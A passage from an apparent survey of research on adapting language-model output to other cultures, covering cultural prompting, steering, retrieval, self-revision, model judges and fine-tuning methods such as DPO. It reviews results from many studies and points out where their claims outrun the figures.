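| Hindi | 31% | 57% | 4.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

YaPO improved multiple-choice scores considerably, but apart from Hindi it barely changed scores on written answers, which are closer to adaptation. Simple steering seriously damaged the written answers. This seems to contradict Veselovsky and colleagues, whose steered stories held up well. But Bounhar and colleagues report that the method is very sensitive to steering strength, and a strength that suits one model may be far too high for another.

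The larger Gemma was tested only in Arabic, where YaPO raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 24.1% to 25.6%. An older method that learns an ordinary vector reached 26.5%.

Bounhar and colleagues write that YaPO consistently closes the explicit–implicit gap, but their multiple-choice figures don't really support this. In Spanish, the small model originally scored 31% when the prompt named the country and 20% when it didn't. YaPO raised these scores to 46% and 32%, but the gap grew from 11 points to over 14. In English, the gap narrowed by about two points. Gemini wrote the answers in the dataset, so some of the improvement may come from learning to match Gemini's choices.

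### Sandbags and folding phones

Models make some mistakes no matter what hints they get. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on questions about images from Korea, first in the vague form people naturally use and then with the missing details filled in. Models shown orange bags beside a country road called them road safety markers or wasp traps. Korean drivers know the bags hold sand for icy winter roads. All the leading models tested also mistook a Korean folding phone for a Sony, a Nokia or another global brand.

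Once the questions were explicit, missing cultural knowledge accounted for 19.0% of the remaining errors, up from 12.7%. Because these figures are shares of the errors, the increase doesn't mean that more detail caused more cultural mistakes. Most of the other errors were failures of general reasoning, and hardly any came from poor Korean.

Models have the least knowledge of cultures that seldom appear in their training text. Li and colleagues studied 110 cultures and found that, for some of the rarest, OLMo-7B produced no food or clothing it had memorized in connection with the culture. Neither a prompt nor a vector can draw out knowledge that a model doesn't have. But OLMo-7B is a small model, and a larger one trained on more text would presumably have fewer gaps.

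A model that adapts a text also needs knowledge of what people in the target country have never come across. None of these tests measured that, since they cover what people eat, celebrate or call their children. Jin and colleagues had to ask young Chinese consumers whether they knew raspberries, and most didn't. People rarely write about fruits they have never heard of, so a model's training text could contain a great deal about Chinese food and almost nothing about which fruits are unfamiliar in China.

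## Fixing adaptation with prompts, retrieved facts and self-revision

Most people who use a language model can change only what they type into it. They can name the reader's country, paste in some facts about it, or ask the model to criticize and revise its own draft. If Zou and colleagues are right about what current models can do, none of these fixes works reliably.

### Naming the country

Cultural prompting takes one sentence. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, ran the first large test of it. They used ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which ask people around the world about matters such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. The answers give each country a position on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity, and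 the other runs from traditional to secular values. A model that answers the same questions gets a position too. Its error for a country is the straight-line distance between the two points:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

When the prompt named no country, five OpenAI models all landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. The researchers then asked each model to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. These are the results for the three newest models:

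| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The averages hide large differences between countries. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finnish ones, so naming Finland could hardly have helped, but that doesn't explain why the distance grew so much. Perhaps the model exaggerated whatever it associates with Finns. The distance also grew for Taiwan, even though it started at 2.40.

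Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, repeated the exercise with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They covered six countries and used a different questionnaire, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Naming the country brought seven models' answers closer to the real survey results overall, by 17% for GPT-5 and 13% for Claude Opus 4. Llama 3.1's answers moved 27% further away.

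In the strangest case, all eight models scored closer to Americans than to the French when told to answer as French people. This result depends partly on the constants in the equations that turn answers into scores. Luther and Brown set these constants so that the middle of each scale was 50. Different constants would shift every model's scores together and might change which country a model was closest to.

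### Placebos and tone of voice

If one extra sentence can change a model's answers, an irrelevant sentence might change them too. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding either cultural details or culturally irrelevant ones to prompts, using some questions that were supposed to depend on culture and some that were not. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed their answers considerably with both kinds of detail and on both kinds of question. Only GPT-4 was stable. If a user of the other three names a country and gets a different answer, they can't tell whether the model has adapted or just reacted to a longer prompt.

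*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports slightly more encouraging results. Details about a person's background changed the ratings that models gave to texts more systematically than irrelevant details did, so the models were not responding to the background details purely at random. But irrelevant details also changed the ratings, sometimes by more than background details did.

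The tone of a prompt can also move a model on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to 12 models in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten descriptions of the person answering. None of the prompts named a country. Changing only the tone moved one small Mistral model by 2.41 units and a small Qwen model by only 0.11. For comparison, naming the country brought GPT-4o 0.85 units closer to its target on average.

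They summarized the problem as a ratio of noise to signal for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answers vary between repeated runs of the same prompt, the second how much they vary between wordings, and the third how much average answers vary between models. Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point question vary by 0.3 between runs and by 0.9 between wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.0. The ratio is 1.2, so the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations that Nguyen and Ahmad could measure. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

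Some of these high ratios may be misleading. The denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries differ. All the models that could be placed on the map leaned toward self-expression, and where models agree, even modest noise produces a high ratio. Still, the concern doesn't rest on this measure alone. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that in *Randomness, Not Representation*, trivial format changes moved answers more than differences between cultures did.

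Tao and colleagues averaged each model's answers over ten prompt wordings, which cancels out much of the noise. A teacher who types only one wording gets an answer without the benefit of that averaging.

### Searching for a better prompt

Software can search for a good prompt wording. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) had one model propose instructions and another answer the survey questions with each of them. The software kept the instruction that brought the answers closest to those of real people. The researchers then tested it on countries that were not used in the search.

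The table gives the average distance on the same kind of map. The handwritten prompt began "You are a citizen of" and named the country. The last column gives the results for the most successful of the four search methods.

| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
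| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The prompt found by the search did better than the handwritten one for every model except Llama 3.3. This fix is still applied at the time of use, and a company could run the search once and give the resulting prompt to all its users.

The method is harder to extend to adapted texts because the search works by improving a score. For a survey, that score is the distance between the model's answers and a country's real answers. An adapted wine review has no such measure, so a person or another model would have to score every attempt.

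### Survey answers and rewritten texts

A model that matches Jordanians' average views on national pride may still be unable to find a suitable replacement for a bake sale. Surveys measure values, but most of the failures described earlier involved foods, festivals, jokes and manners. Answering a survey is also easier than adapting a text, because the model picks an answer instead of writing one. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury point out in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that writing an answer is inherently harder because there are so many more possible outputs. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that their results carry over to longer texts.

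When a model rewrites a text, the effect of a cultural prompt depends on the type of item being adapted. The effect differed between the wine reviews and the names in the maths problems.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing adaptation in *MAKIEVAL*. They asked seven models for short texts in 13 languages about everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner. Software picked out the foods, books, clothes and similar items, and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that often records where a thing comes from. One score is the share of items that belong to the country in the prompt.

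The models tended to show more cultural awareness in English than in other languages. This seems to conflict with *The Masked Advantage*, where the newest commercial models answered most cultural questions better in the local language. However, Zhao and colleagues tested writing, while *The Masked Advantage* tested choosing answers, and Zhao and colleagues' models were older and mostly smaller. Bad prompts may also have contributed to the weaker results in other languages. In the researchers' illustration, the Arabic prompt uses "Sino" for China, which is not its Arabic name, and in the model's response the diner is served rice and grilled meat.

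The scoring also rewards clichés. A story in which a Chinese person eats Peking duck every night would score much higher than one in which they eat leftover rice.

### Working out who is asking

People seldom tell a chatbot where they live, but their messages often reveal it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations with clues to the user's country, such as buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asks about a photograph, for example what temperature it shows. The model should answer in Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American. They tested ten countries and five kinds of measurement, including distance, room size and price.

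When asked, the best model in each family named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time with one clue and nearly always with two. Its choice of units improved much more slowly with more clues. The models could identify where the user lived and which units people there use, but they often failed to combine these facts.

An extra instruction to infer the user's background before answering closed most of this gap. With it, the strongest models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models also improved but remained well behind.

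This is the best result for any prompt described here. Like the self-explanation prompt in the wine study, this prompt spelled out a step the model would otherwise have skipped. But units are an unusually easy case. France has one official temperature scale, which a model only has to recall once it has identified a French user, while there is no standard replacement for a raspberry.

Asking a model to reason step by step, without telling it what to reason about, has had mixed results. It improved the choice of units, but by less than the specific instruction did. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered the scores of 12 small models by about four points on quizzes about Indonesian and Arab customs. The size of the drop means little, because many of those models scored close to chance on the Arab questions even without the prompt, but the result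 gives no reason to expect reasoning alone to help.

### Looking things up

Retrieval adds outside information to the prompt. It usually works like this:

1. Someone assembles a collection of facts or examples, and software converts each one into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The software converts the user's request into a vector in the same way.
3. It finds the entries whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the request's.
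4. It pastes those entries into the prompt, and the model writes its answer with them in view.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a request has the vector (1, 2). A fact with the vector (2, 4) points the same way and scores 1, while a fact with the vector (2, −1) is at a right angle to it and scores 0. The software would choose the first fact.

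Tonga and colleagues built their collection by questioning GPT-4o about daily life in five countries. They stored its answers as chains of events, in which one action leads to another, such as the steps from a marriage proposal to a wedding. They then had three small open models write short stories in English about China, Indonesia and Egypt. Each model wrote with no help, with five separate facts from an older collection called Mango, or with one chain. Two local evaluators per country scored the stories from 1 to 10. The table shows the scores for cultural relevance, averaged over the three models:

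| Country | No help | Five facts | One chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Indonesia | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Egypt | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

Chains raised the score for all nine combinations of model and country, and the stories also became slightly more coherent, probably because a chain of events supplies part of a plot as well as cultural information. Isolated facts, which supply only the information, barely helped.

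The same collection helped much less on the quizzes. The best version raised the average score by 1.2 points for Indonesia and 0.4 for the Arab countries, and some versions lowered the Arab countries' scores.

Small models gain from this partly because it gives them a larger model's knowledge. GPT-4o would presumably gain less from its own facts, although including them in the prompt might make it more likely to use them. The collection is also uneven. Local evaluators judged 57% of the English entries about Egypt to be specific to the country, but only 13% of the Arabic ones. Most of the rest were true but would apply almost anywhere.

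Retrieved examples can serve the same purpose as retrieved facts. *Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder* (Kianimoghadam Jouneghani, 2026) proposes this for spotting manipulative news in Farsi and Italian. For each article, the software would look up similar ones in the same language, along with native speakers' explanations of what is wrong with them. The planned experiments compare retrieved examples with fixed ones and vary the language of the instructions separately, so that the two effects can be told apart. The paper has no results yet, and its before-and-after example, in which the model learns to recognize an article that blames all of Iran's economic troubles on sanctions, is hypothetical.

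Retrieval for adaptation also depends on the model identifying what to look up. If it doesn't flag the raspberry as a problem, nothing prompts it to search for a replacement. Even when the search succeeds, the model may rely too heavily on a few results, as the recipe models did.

### Draft, criticize, rewrite

Like human translators, models can revise their own drafts. In self-revision, a model lists the faults in its draft and writes a new version that fixes them. It can repeat this until it finds no more faults. A team of agents divides the same work among several copies of one model or among different models. One might translate, another might play a reader in Karachi, and a third might act as editor and combine their suggestions.

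Self-revision suits some of the failures described earlier, where the model has the knowledge it needs but didn't apply it while writing. A model that has changed Easter to Eid but kept the egg hunt might catch the mistake on a second reading, because it probably knows how people celebrate Eid. It might also notice that naan can't spell anything.

Revision helps less when the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. If three copies of one model all assume that Chinese readers know raspberries, discussing the draft won't reveal the mistake. Asking one copy to play a Chinese reader may help, but it is still the same model. In MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture — and how to fix them* (2025), GPT-4o played readers from India, Mexico and the United States. It found 65% of the culture-specific items in a set of book reviews, but only 49% of the passages it flagged were culture-specific.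 With a critic like that, a draft containing ten such items would keep three or four of them, and the writer would also change about seven phrases unnecessarily.

More rounds of revision can make this worse. Revising until the critic accepts the text provides no information about what readers think, so the result is only as good as the critic's judgment. If the critic rewards hieroglyphs, for example, the loop will produce the story of Ka-Ra and his wooden kite.

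### Do model judges agree with local readers?

Researchers check a model judge by having people from the target culture score the same texts. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-written stories, as did five models, including GPT-5.5. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on 1,238 answers about the culture of the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest peoples. Tonga and colleagues checked GPT-4o in a similar way on their stories.

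Agreement varied widely within each study. The Igbo figures are chance-corrected agreement and the others are correlations, but 1 is perfect in every case.

| Judge | Stronger agreement | Weaker agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, African stories | 0.70 with Hausa raters | 0.28 with amaXhosa raters |
| GPT-4o, cultural relevance of stories | 0.8 in local languages | 0.4 in English |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Igbo answers | 0.83 on one criterion | 0.10 on another |

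The amaXhosa raters agreed with one another less than the Hausa raters did. This limits how well any judge could match them, but the limit is higher than 0.28. None of the five models' scores had a statistically significant correlation with the amaXhosa raters' scores. On the weakest Igbo criterion, Gemini's average score was almost ten times the annotator's. The annotator gave nearly every answer a zero on that criterion, which tends to lower the agreement figure, but a revision loop with Gemini as the judge would still have approved many answers that the annotator rejected.

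Model judges can also be stricter than human ones. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly scored language lessons in ten African languages lower than native speakers did, and the size of the gap varied by language. A developer therefore can't correct a judge by shifting every score by the same amount.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings from American and Chinese settings for *Jury Duty*, the most detailed study of the problem. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered a question of taste or suitability about each picture on a five-point scale. People within each group largely agreed, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in China see such shops as a source of fresh, reliable meals.

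Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated the same pictures. They seldom gave a 1 or a 2. When the Americans' average rating was 2 or lower, the models rated the picture that low only 10% to 24% of the time. For Chinese pictures, the models' ratings differed from the American ratings by an average of 1.83 points, but from the Chinese ratings by only 0.94.

This doesn't mean that the models have Chinese tastes, because a judge that avoids low scores will score more like whichever group is more lenient. Lee and colleagues chose many pictures because the two groups were likely to disagree about them, and on the Chinese pictures the Chinese annotators were usually more lenient.

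Telling the judging models whose taste to apply helped somewhat. When the assigned persona matched the culture of the picture, the average error against that culture's annotators was 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it didn't. But on pictures that Americans disliked, even the most effective American persona raised the share of low scores to only 22% to 27%. Showing the models five rated examples, one for each point on the scale, made matters slightly worse, and they gave more 5s but no more 1s or 2s.

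This evidence comes from pictures rather than texts, and ten annotators are too few to represent two countries. The tendency to avoid low scores is still worrying for self-revision, because a model used as a critic has to give bad drafts low scores and identify the phrases at fault. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can find cultural errors in long answers, cites earlier work in which models and people agreed only moderately about which words to mark.

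### Stronger models

The most recent models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. So far, better models have reduced the problem where there is a definite right answer. The larger models in Miao and colleagues' study nearly always chose the right units when given the extra instruction, but the smaller ones did not. GPT-4 ignored irrelevant details that changed weaker models' answers. Leading models from 2025 replaced foreign names that Gemini 1.5 Pro had often left in place.

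Progress is harder to find on tasks that call for judgement. In Luther and Brown's survey test, GPT-4, released in 2023, came closer to the six countries' answers than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 wrote the best marketing emails, but even these were slightly awkward on average. GPT-5.5 judged African stories no better than an open Qwen model, whose ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the Hausa raters and 0.29 with those of the amaXhosa raters.

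These comparisons come from different tasks, and hardly any involve rewriting a text for new readers. Repeating the wine experiment with a current model would provide more evidence about adaptation than all the survey results together, and it would cost very little.

### What a reliable fix would have to do

A fix is unreliable if it works only with certain wordings of the prompt. A fair test would phrase the same request in ten or more ways and report the worst result as well as the average. It would also report both the worst and the average result across cultures. Suppose a prompt raises a text's familiarity score by two points for readers in Jordan and India, and lowers it by one point for readers in Finland. The average gain is one point, but a Finnish publisher would be better off without the prompt.

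The test would also need to include several kinds of text, because a prompt that works for maths problems may ruin a joke. And it would have to measure what the adaptation loses. Readers in the target country can say whether a text is clear and natural, but only someone who can read both versions can tell whether it still means the same thing.

Cultural prompting does not work reliably across cultures, even for survey answers. Miao and colleagues' instruction worked across ten countries, but only for units of measurement. The chains of events improved stories about all three countries, but those stories were not adaptations, so the model had no original meaning to preserve. The wine study did adapt existing reviews, where self-explanation made them more familiar but less faithful to the originals.

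## Fine-tuning models for cultural adaptation

The wine study's forecast that models will need fine-tuning is hard to check because researchers have seldom trained a model to adapt texts. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called cultural adaptation "rather understudied" in language technology and noted that earlier work had focused on cultural norms. Most training experiments since then have tested models with questions about culture, but two from 2026 used real social media posts and memes.

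### What a training example looks like

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. The request might be to adapt the dish name 蚂蚁上树 for an English menu, and the answer would be "Sauteed Vermicelli with Minced Pork". Software goes through the answer piece by piece and adjusts the weights so that the model would be more likely to write it. The quantity it tries to reduce, called the loss, is

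L = −Σ log P(next piece of the answer | request and answer so far)

If the model gives "Vermicelli" a probability of 1/4, that word adds 1.39 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the word adds 0.69.

One such pair teaches the model little more than one dish name. The model may learn from thousands of them a general habit of naming ingredients instead of translating metaphors. But the examples don't include the reason for the habit, so the model may also remove the ants from a dish's name in a memoir, where the literal name should stay.

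Preference training pairs a request with a better and a worse answer. Suppose the request is to adapt a maths problem about an Easter egg hunt for pupils in Pakistan. In the better answer, the children count the coins they received at Eid, while the worse one keeps the egg hunt and moves it to Eid. The model learns to favour the first answer over the second, whereas supervised training would show it only the first.

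The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant that the researchers choose. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the coins and halves that of the egg hunt, the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1.

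The loss would be the same if the coins became half as likely and the egg hunt an eighth as likely. DPO rewards only making the good answer more likely relative to the bad one, so the good answer can still become less likely overall, and the model may start to write something that appears in neither answer.

### Opinions as training data

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), an early and inexpensive attempt, paired 50 questions from the World Values Survey with typical answers from nine cultures. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the training answer is "Strongly agree" for Arabic culture and "Disagree" for English-speaking culture. Rephrasing the questions with help from GPT-4 added about 500 examples per culture. Some of the rephrasing went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, making your parents proud becomes a wish to "bring vanity to my parents".

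Fine-tuning a version of GPT-3.5 on these examples cost $6. The trained models scored 8.1% higher on average than the original and about as well as GPT-4. They also did well on general reasoning and maths problems, which suggests they had not forgotten much. But in nearly all the cultural tests, the models had to recognize things like hate speech, offensive language and spam. One task was open-ended, and none involved adapting a text.

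It isn't obvious why training on opinions about political leaders would help a model recognize spam. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on newer small models and found that the training seems to have taught them to answer in the expected format, which helps on any test, whatever its link to culture. After survey training, both the basic version of Llama 3.1 and the version that already followed instructions gave fewer unusable answers. On tests of offensive language, the basic version's score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but the other version's fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

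The same researchers asked whether survey training makes cultures look more alike. They trained a separate add-on set of weights, called an adapter, for each of ten cultures, and tested every adapter on every culture. Their measure compares each culture's own adapter with the best of the ten:

D = average over cultures of (own adapter's score / best adapter's score)

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on the Korean test and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average. Llama's average was 0.76, so a culture's own adapter often did worse than one trained for another culture.

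Adilazuarda and colleagues read the low value of D as a sign that survey data homogenize cultures, but D can't establish that. If all ten adapters were identical, each would tie for best on every test, and D would be 1, the maximum. A low D instead shows that training on a culture's survey answers gave no particular advantage on that culture's own test, which is just as much a problem for the method.

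### Descriptions of what people do

Descriptions of customs seem closer than opinions to what a model needs to adapt a text. CultureBank, a 2024 project, extracts such descriptions from social media, according to Pawar and colleagues. Because it contains descriptions rather than adapted texts, a model trained on it would still have to learn how to use them in a recipe or a joke.

Such collections are uneven in quality. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched CultureBank and three similar resources for examples to include in *CARE*, their own training set. From all four, they obtained only 61 examples for Arab culture, 60 for Chinese and 50 for Japanese, and they had to tone down stereotypes and sweeping claims. One existing dataset included the claim that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish.

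Adilazuarda and colleagues tested the idea with two other sources: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of short everyday situations that illustrate social norms. The table gives D for three models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
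| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

According to the paper's summary, both kinds of narrative consistently improve the models. The paper's figures support this for NormAd, but Wikipedia made two of the three models slightly worse, and combining all the sources was no better than using the survey alone for any of them.

Some of the training also had serious side effects. On a general knowledge exam with four options per question, Gemma scored about 8 out of 100 after training on Wikipedia or NormAd alone. Guessing would have earned about 25, so forgotten facts can't fully explain the low score. The model had probably stopped following the exam's instructions, as the researchers suspect. After training on all three sources, it scored 65.

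### Preferences of native speakers

Guo and colleagues wanted judgements from people who know the culture. Their dataset has 3,490 questions about customs, foods, proverbs and the like, most of them about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture. Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the best and worst answers to each question became a DPO pair. The researchers then compared trained models with the same models given a role to play in the prompt. These are average scores on questions about Chinese culture, as judged by GPT-4o:

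| Model | No help | Role-play prompt | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 6.49 | 6.40 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.29 | 7.94 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.78 | 4.09 | 4.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.61 |

DPO beat the role-play prompt in 9 of 12 cases with the Arabic and Japanese questions included. Supervised training on the same questions was much less reliable and lowered Gemma's Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49. DPO also improved most results on two outside tests of cultural knowledge and didn't reduce general ability.

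Mistral hardly improved, and Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training requires a model to have some cultural knowledge already. This training mainly changes which of its possible answers a model prefers, while adding knowledge takes far more text. Developers in Japan had already produced a version of Llama, called Swallow, by training it extensively on Japanese text. Swallow scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, compared with 2.63 for the original Llama. DPO raised Swallow's score to 6.01 and the original's to only 3.11. GPT-4o scored 8.27 without DPO.

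The team also varied which cultures the pairs were about. Training only on pairs about foreign cultures gave worse results on the local culture than training on local pairs, and training on the same number of pairs from a mix of both gave the best results. This is some evidence that training on foreign cultures can help with the local one, but not that it can replace local training.

None of this tested adaptation, and a good score might even be a misleading measure of it. Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators could immediately answer only 71%, 74% and 63% of the questions about their own cultures. A model trained to answer all of them knows more than its readers, so it could easily leave in things they don't know.

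### A cultural profile inside the model

Shen, Cai and colleagues went further in *CALM*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, by adding components to a model. One component separates a text's content from two kinds of cultural signals, one including idioms and titles and the other tone and formality. Training moves the internal representations of texts from the same culture closer together and those from different cultures further apart. The system combines the signals into a cultural profile. After producing an answer, it estimates which profile the answer fits, and tries again if that profile is too far from the original one.

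CALM, which is built on Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, scored 89.1 out of 100 at telling true statements about cultures from false ones, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 at recognizing what people in five English-speaking countries consider hate speech (84% to 78%). The remaining tests covered social bias and human values. Again, none of the tests involved adapting a text.

Shen and colleagues attribute the results to their design rather than the size of the underlying model. But the score on cultural statements was only 76.8 with the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, and their main comparison doesn't include the large Qwen3 without the additions. Removing individual components lowered the score by up to nine points, so the design probably contributes something. The final self-check is the part most relevant to adaptation because it might catch a text that still reads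 as American.

### Prompt, vector or new weights

The studies above rarely compare fine-tuning with a good fix applied at the time of use. Manev (2026) makes this comparison in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, using the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Some factual questions have several acceptable answers, and models may prefer different ones in different languages. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for instance, was a citizen of both the Soviet Union and France. Manev aimed to make the model give the same answers to questions in English as it would if asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

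The study used the same pairs of answers to compute steering vectors and to train DPO adapters. The persona prompt needed no pairs, and simply told the model to think like a typical person from the country. There were three checks:

- The first measured how far the model's answers were from those it gives in the target language. Zero means identical.
- The second measured how much each method disturbed answers to ordinary facts that had needed no correction.
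- The third used 50 everyday scenarios per country, each with an English-centred option and a local one, such as having dinner in Spain at 6:30 or 9:30 p.m.

These are averages over the three languages. The first column uses the version of the answer pairs that gave the clearest results.

| Method | Distance from target answers | Disturbance of ordinary facts | Local option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
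| None | 0.52 | – | 33% |
| Persona prompt | 0.43 | 0.003 | 86% |
| Steering | 0.46 | 0.018 | 33% |
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.002 | 33% |

All three methods moved the disputed answers in the right direction. The differences between them were small, and that test had only about 25 subjects per language. Steering did the most damage to answers on other subjects, and DPO did the least. With one set of pairs, the Bulgarian steering vector worsened the answers on 182 ordinary subjects and improved them on 36.

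The prompt did far better than the adapters in the last column, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The prompt named the country, and a model told to think like a Spaniard can easily pick the later dinner. The adapters had learned from pairs about things like citizenship and occupations, which contain no information about dinner, and this training didn't transfer to the everyday cultural scenarios. When Manev trained adapters on those scenarios instead, the factual answers also moved a little toward the target language, though usually less than with factual pairs.

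Fine-tuning can also damage a model's internal representations, and Manev cites earlier research on this risk. The small disturbance score for DPO suggests that it did little harm to the model's answers about ordinary facts. But because the experiment measured only answers, it can't rule out internal damage that other tasks would reveal.

### Posts and memes

The best evidence for fine-tuning comes from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network known in English as RedNote. In *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models to translate Chinese posts and comments into English. Such posts are full of slang. The word 硬控 comes from gaming, where it means immobilizing an opponent, but people also use it for content they can't stop watching, so translating it as "forcibly controlled" would confuse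 an English reader.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro translated three million posts. A separate model, trained partly on human ratings, judged whether each translation would work for its readers. Gemini revised the failures once, and the Qwen models were trained on the 2.4 million translations that passed. The Qwen models then translated difficult posts themselves, and reinforcement learning favoured the translations that the judge scored highly.

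People then rated translations of 980 newer posts from 0 to 3. The table shows the share that scored 2 or 3.

| Model | Before training | After supervised training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 69% | 90% | 91% |
| 27 billion | 78% | 90% | 93% |
| 35 billion | 75% | 87% | 91% |

These gains are large, and human raters measured them on real texts. Nearly all the improvement came from the supervised stage. For the smallest model, the second stage produced about six more acceptable posts out of 980. Human raters put that model's gain from supervised training at 21 points. Gemini, also used as a rater, put it at 34, perhaps because the trained models had learned to write like Gemini.

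But the experiment doesn't show that adaptation requires fine-tuning. Gemini produced the training translations with only a prompt and, where necessary, feedback. The smaller models learned to imitate what Gemini could already do, and Wu and colleagues describe the smaller models' scores as approaching those of larger systems. The trained models also write a short analysis of the context and the tricky expressions before they translate. This resembles the self-explanation prompt in the wine study and may account for part of the gain.

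The training also made the models' output on general texts match reference translations less closely. They rendered a phrase about assisting President Carter "in diplomatically handling world affairs" as helping him "handle a lot of international stuff". That wording would be fine in a comment thread, but it is a bad translation in a biography. It happened because the model had overfitted to one kind of text.

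Memes are harder to adapt because the joke still has to work. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined fine-tuning with steps at the time of use in *TransMeme*, a system for adapting memes between Chinese and English. A large Qwen model, Qwen3-Max, first plans what to keep, rephrase or replace. A smaller one with eight billion weights writes the new text, and Qwen3-Max then critiques it. The researchers trained only the smaller model, using DPO on 1,000 slang expressions, each with several translations ranked by people.

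On 200 memes, the fine-tuned writer's text averaged 4.18 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the same model without fine-tuning. Qwen3-Max, a larger model not trained for the task, scored 3.84, so switching to it produced about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning. Qwen3-Max was also the judge, and any bias toward its own writing would have narrowed the fine-tuned model's lead, but no people compared the three.

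The planning step needed no cultural fine-tuning and was at least as important where it applied. For 181 memes that required it, leaving it out reduced the average score from 3.98 to 1.57. Even with both methods, the system failed to rank first on 400 of 1,000 memes. Zheng and colleagues attributed 271 of these failures to weak humour and only 21 to gaps in cultural knowledge.

### Google's translation models

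*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma 3 on translations and then applied reinforcement learning with several automatic judges. One of the judges penalizes phrases that don't sound like a native speaker's.

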